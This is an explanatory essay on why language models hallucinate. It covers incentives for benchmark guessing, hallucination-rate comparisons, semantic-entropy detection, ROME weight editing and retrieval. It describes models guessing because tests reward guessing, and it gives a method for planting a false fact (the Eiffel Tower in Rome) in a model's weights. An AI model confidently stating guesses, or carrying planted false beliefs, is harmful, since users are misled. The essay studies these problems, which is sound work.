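The proof is short. Every error that the model accepts in the quiz has a probability above the threshold $1/|E|$, so a model that accepts many errors will often produce them. If the model rejects many valid answers and $\delta$ is small, much of its probability lies on answers below the threshold. Valid answers there can hold at most $|V|/|E|$ of the model's total probability, so the rest of the probability below the threshold must be on errors.

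For a birthday there is one valid date and 364 errors, so $|V|/|E|$ is about 0.003. A model with no information about a person's birthday can do no better than chance in the quiz, so $q$ is 0.5 and the bound is close to 1. Kalai and colleagues also relate the error rate to how often facts occur in the training data. If a fifth of the birthdays there appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but its $\delta$ would be large because that answer is rare in its training data.

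Further training could teach a model to decline. Kalai and colleagues think that it often fails to because most of the tests by which developers compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for none. Suppose that an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, that a right answer scores 1, that a wrong one costs $\lambda$, and that declining scores 0. Answering then pays on average if

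$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{that is, if } p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With no penalty for errors, $\lambda$ is 0 and any guess is worth making, even a guess at someone's birthday that has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues propose that each test should state a confidence threshold $t$ in its instructions and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%.

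In 2025, OpenAI published an example alongside the paper, comparing two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |

o4-mini ranks higher under the usual scoring, although three quarters of its answers were false. A penalty of about 0.04 points per error would reverse the ranking.

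The argument about pretraining is a proof, but it covers only models that have had no further training and assumes that all the training data is true. Models can make further errors by learning from false texts or misreading documents. The argument about scoring concerns incentives, and the evidence for it is less direct. Kalai and colleagues showed that most of the popular tests they examined give no credit for declining to answer, but they did not show that changing the tests would reduce errors. Developers also train models on their own reward signals, which may or may not resemble public tests.

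A penalty also works only if the model can estimate $p$. Koriat and Goldsmith's deceptive questions gave people misplaced confidence, and a familiar name can have a similar effect on a model that lacks the facts. Wei Xing (2025) objects in *Why OpenAI's Solution to AI Hallucinations Would Kill ChatGPT Tomorrow* that users would leave a chatbot that often admitted to not knowing. This may be right for casual questions, but it is less persuasive for medicine or law, where a wrong answer can do far more harm than a missing one.

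### How often leading models guess

Current models differ widely in how readily they decline to answer. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience, whose main score subtracts points for wrong answers but not for declining. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

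The rate leaves out the questions that a model got right, so it is a poor measure of how much the model has stored. Suppose that two models with equally good memories each fail to answer 40 questions out of 100 correctly. At a rate of 59%, one gives about 24 wrong answers, and at 4% the other gives about 2. OpenAI's older pair shows such a gap, with a rate of 99% for o4-mini and 33% for GPT-5 thinking mini, though they got almost the same number of questions right.

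A model can also lower its rate by declining questions it would have answered correctly, because those questions then count among the ones it failed. Like a false-alarm rate reported without a hit rate, a low rate doesn't show how many correct answers the model withheld. A tester could copy Koriat and Goldsmith's design and have each model answer every question in a first round, then let it decline in a second. The first round would measure what the model can recall, and the second how well it chooses which questions to answer.

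Without that test, the safest reading is that most of the spread between 4% and 59% comes from policy. Leading models have trained on much the same public text, so their stored knowledge probably doesn't differ enough to explain it. The Polish models almost never declined, even though their internal activity separated real names from invented ones, so a model can have useful information about its own ignorance and not act on it. Some of the spread may still reflect how good that information is.

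### Asking more than once

Investigators often question a witness again to see whether the story holds, but with people the first interview affects the second. *The Trajectory of Targets and Critical Lures in the Deese/Roediger–McDermott Paradigm*, a review of delayed tests, reports that people who wrongly recall a word missing from the list they studied are more likely to recall it on the next test. Recalling some items can also make related ones harder to recall. Thomas (2010) describes experiments in which an early test made witnesses more open to later misleading information. This effect may be less general than it seemed, since *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a meta-analysis of 433 studies, found no significant overall difference between people who took an early test and those who did not.

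Asking a person the same question twice can still improve accuracy. In *Measuring the Crowd Within*, Vul and Pashler (2008) asked people to estimate quantities, such as the share of the world's airports that are in the United States, and then guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either alone. When people guessed again immediately, averaging helped about a tenth as much as adding a second person's guess would have. After three weeks, when they had presumably forgotten more of their first answer, it helped about a third as much.

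With a language model, there is no need to wait between attempts, because attempts in separate conversations don't affect each other. They vary because the model's words are sampled randomly, and the variation shows how its probability is spread over the possible answers.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) turned this into a test for errors in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*. They sampled several answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, using another model to judge whether each answer implied the other. If a share $p_i$ of the answers falls into group $i$, the semantic entropy is

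$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

Suppose that a model answers ten times where an astronomer was born, and that the true answer is Lyon.

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ten different wordings of "Lyon" | 0 | Right |
| Six "Lyon", three "Geneva", one "Turin" | 0.90 | Right |
| Ten different cities | 2.30 | No majority |
| Nine "Geneva", one "Lyon" | 0.33 | Wrong |

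Without grouping, the ten wordings in the first row would count as ten different answers and have the same entropy as the ten cities. In tests on six open models and five sets of questions, semantic entropy was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 79% of the time on average, compared with 69% for entropy without grouping.

In the last row, the model is wrong nine times out of ten, but it looks more reliable than the model in the second row, which is usually right. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not detect errors that a model makes consistently, for example because it learned them in training. The models that Slocum and colleagues trained to believe that cakes bake at 450 °F would probably score close to zero by this method on a question about oven temperature.

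Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for errors that vary from one attempt to the next, while Kim and colleagues use it for errors that persist through every rephrasing of the question. A detector that catches one kind may therefore miss the other.

A witness can repeat a false memory as consistently as a model repeats a false claim, and the usual remedy in court is to find a second witness. The equivalent for models is to ask one from another developer. A second model is less independent than a second eyewitness, because both models may have learned the same popular mistake from the same texts.

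### Editing the weights

No one can open a person's memory and replace a single fact. Researchers can do roughly that to a language model. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treated one of the model's weight matrices, $W$, as a kind of lookup table. A list of numbers that represents the subject, the key $k_*$, goes in, and a list that carries facts about it comes out. To make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, they worked out the output $v_*$ that would produce this answer and then changed the matrix to

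$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,u^\top}{u^\top k_*}, \qquad u = C^{-1} k_*.$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and using it to choose $u$ changes the outputs for other subjects as little as possible. The edited model also placed the tower in Rome in sentences with different wording.

Editing is much weaker as a general remedy for false facts. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether edits also changed the facts that followed from them. If a model learns that someone has a new brother, its answers about the family's other children should change too. The editing methods often failed at this, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. Editing also requires knowing which fact is wrong, so it suits a changed job title or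 a known mistake but not the many errors that nobody has noticed.

### Looking the answer up

The cartoonist Garry Trudeau clearly remembered family and friends calling with concern after he learned his number in the Vietnam War draft lottery. Dodson and colleagues recount that he believed this for years, until he spoke to them and none of them remembered calling. He concluded that he had imagined the calls and had probably been out having a few beers that night. This evidence came from outside his memory, so it was more effective than any warning or careful question would have been.

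Restudying material corrects people's false memories only partly, if at all. In an experiment by McDermott that Dodson and colleagues describe, people studied and recalled the same word lists five times. Recall of the studied words rose from about 40% to nearly 80%, while false recall of related words missing from the lists fell from 57% to 32%. In other experiments, older adults also recognised more of the studied words with practice, but accepted as many lures (words they hadn't studied) as before.

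Models can answer with the source text in their context, which helps most on subjects they recall poorly. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023) tested models on about 14,000 questions about subjects ranging from famous to obscure. Retrieved passages helped greatly with the obscure subjects, on which larger models did little better than small ones. On famous subjects, the models could often answer correctly without retrieval, and a poor passage could mislead them. The best results came from retrieving only for the less popular subjects.

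A similarity search can still fetch the wrong passage on the right subject. Barman and colleagues found that this became severe when the stored texts were very similar. With a small embedding model, adding 20 passages from the same article for each target made retrieval fail completely. In another test, the right item ranked between second and twentieth in 3.7% of cases. They compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, but it is easier to fix because a program can fetch 20 passages instead of one.

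Looking up a fact helps only when something prompts the search. Trudeau had no reason to check a memory that seemed certain, and a model that searches only when it is unsure will not check claims it consistently gets wrong. Developers would do better to make the search automatic for prices, dates, legal rules and other claims where a mistake has serious consequences and a source exists.
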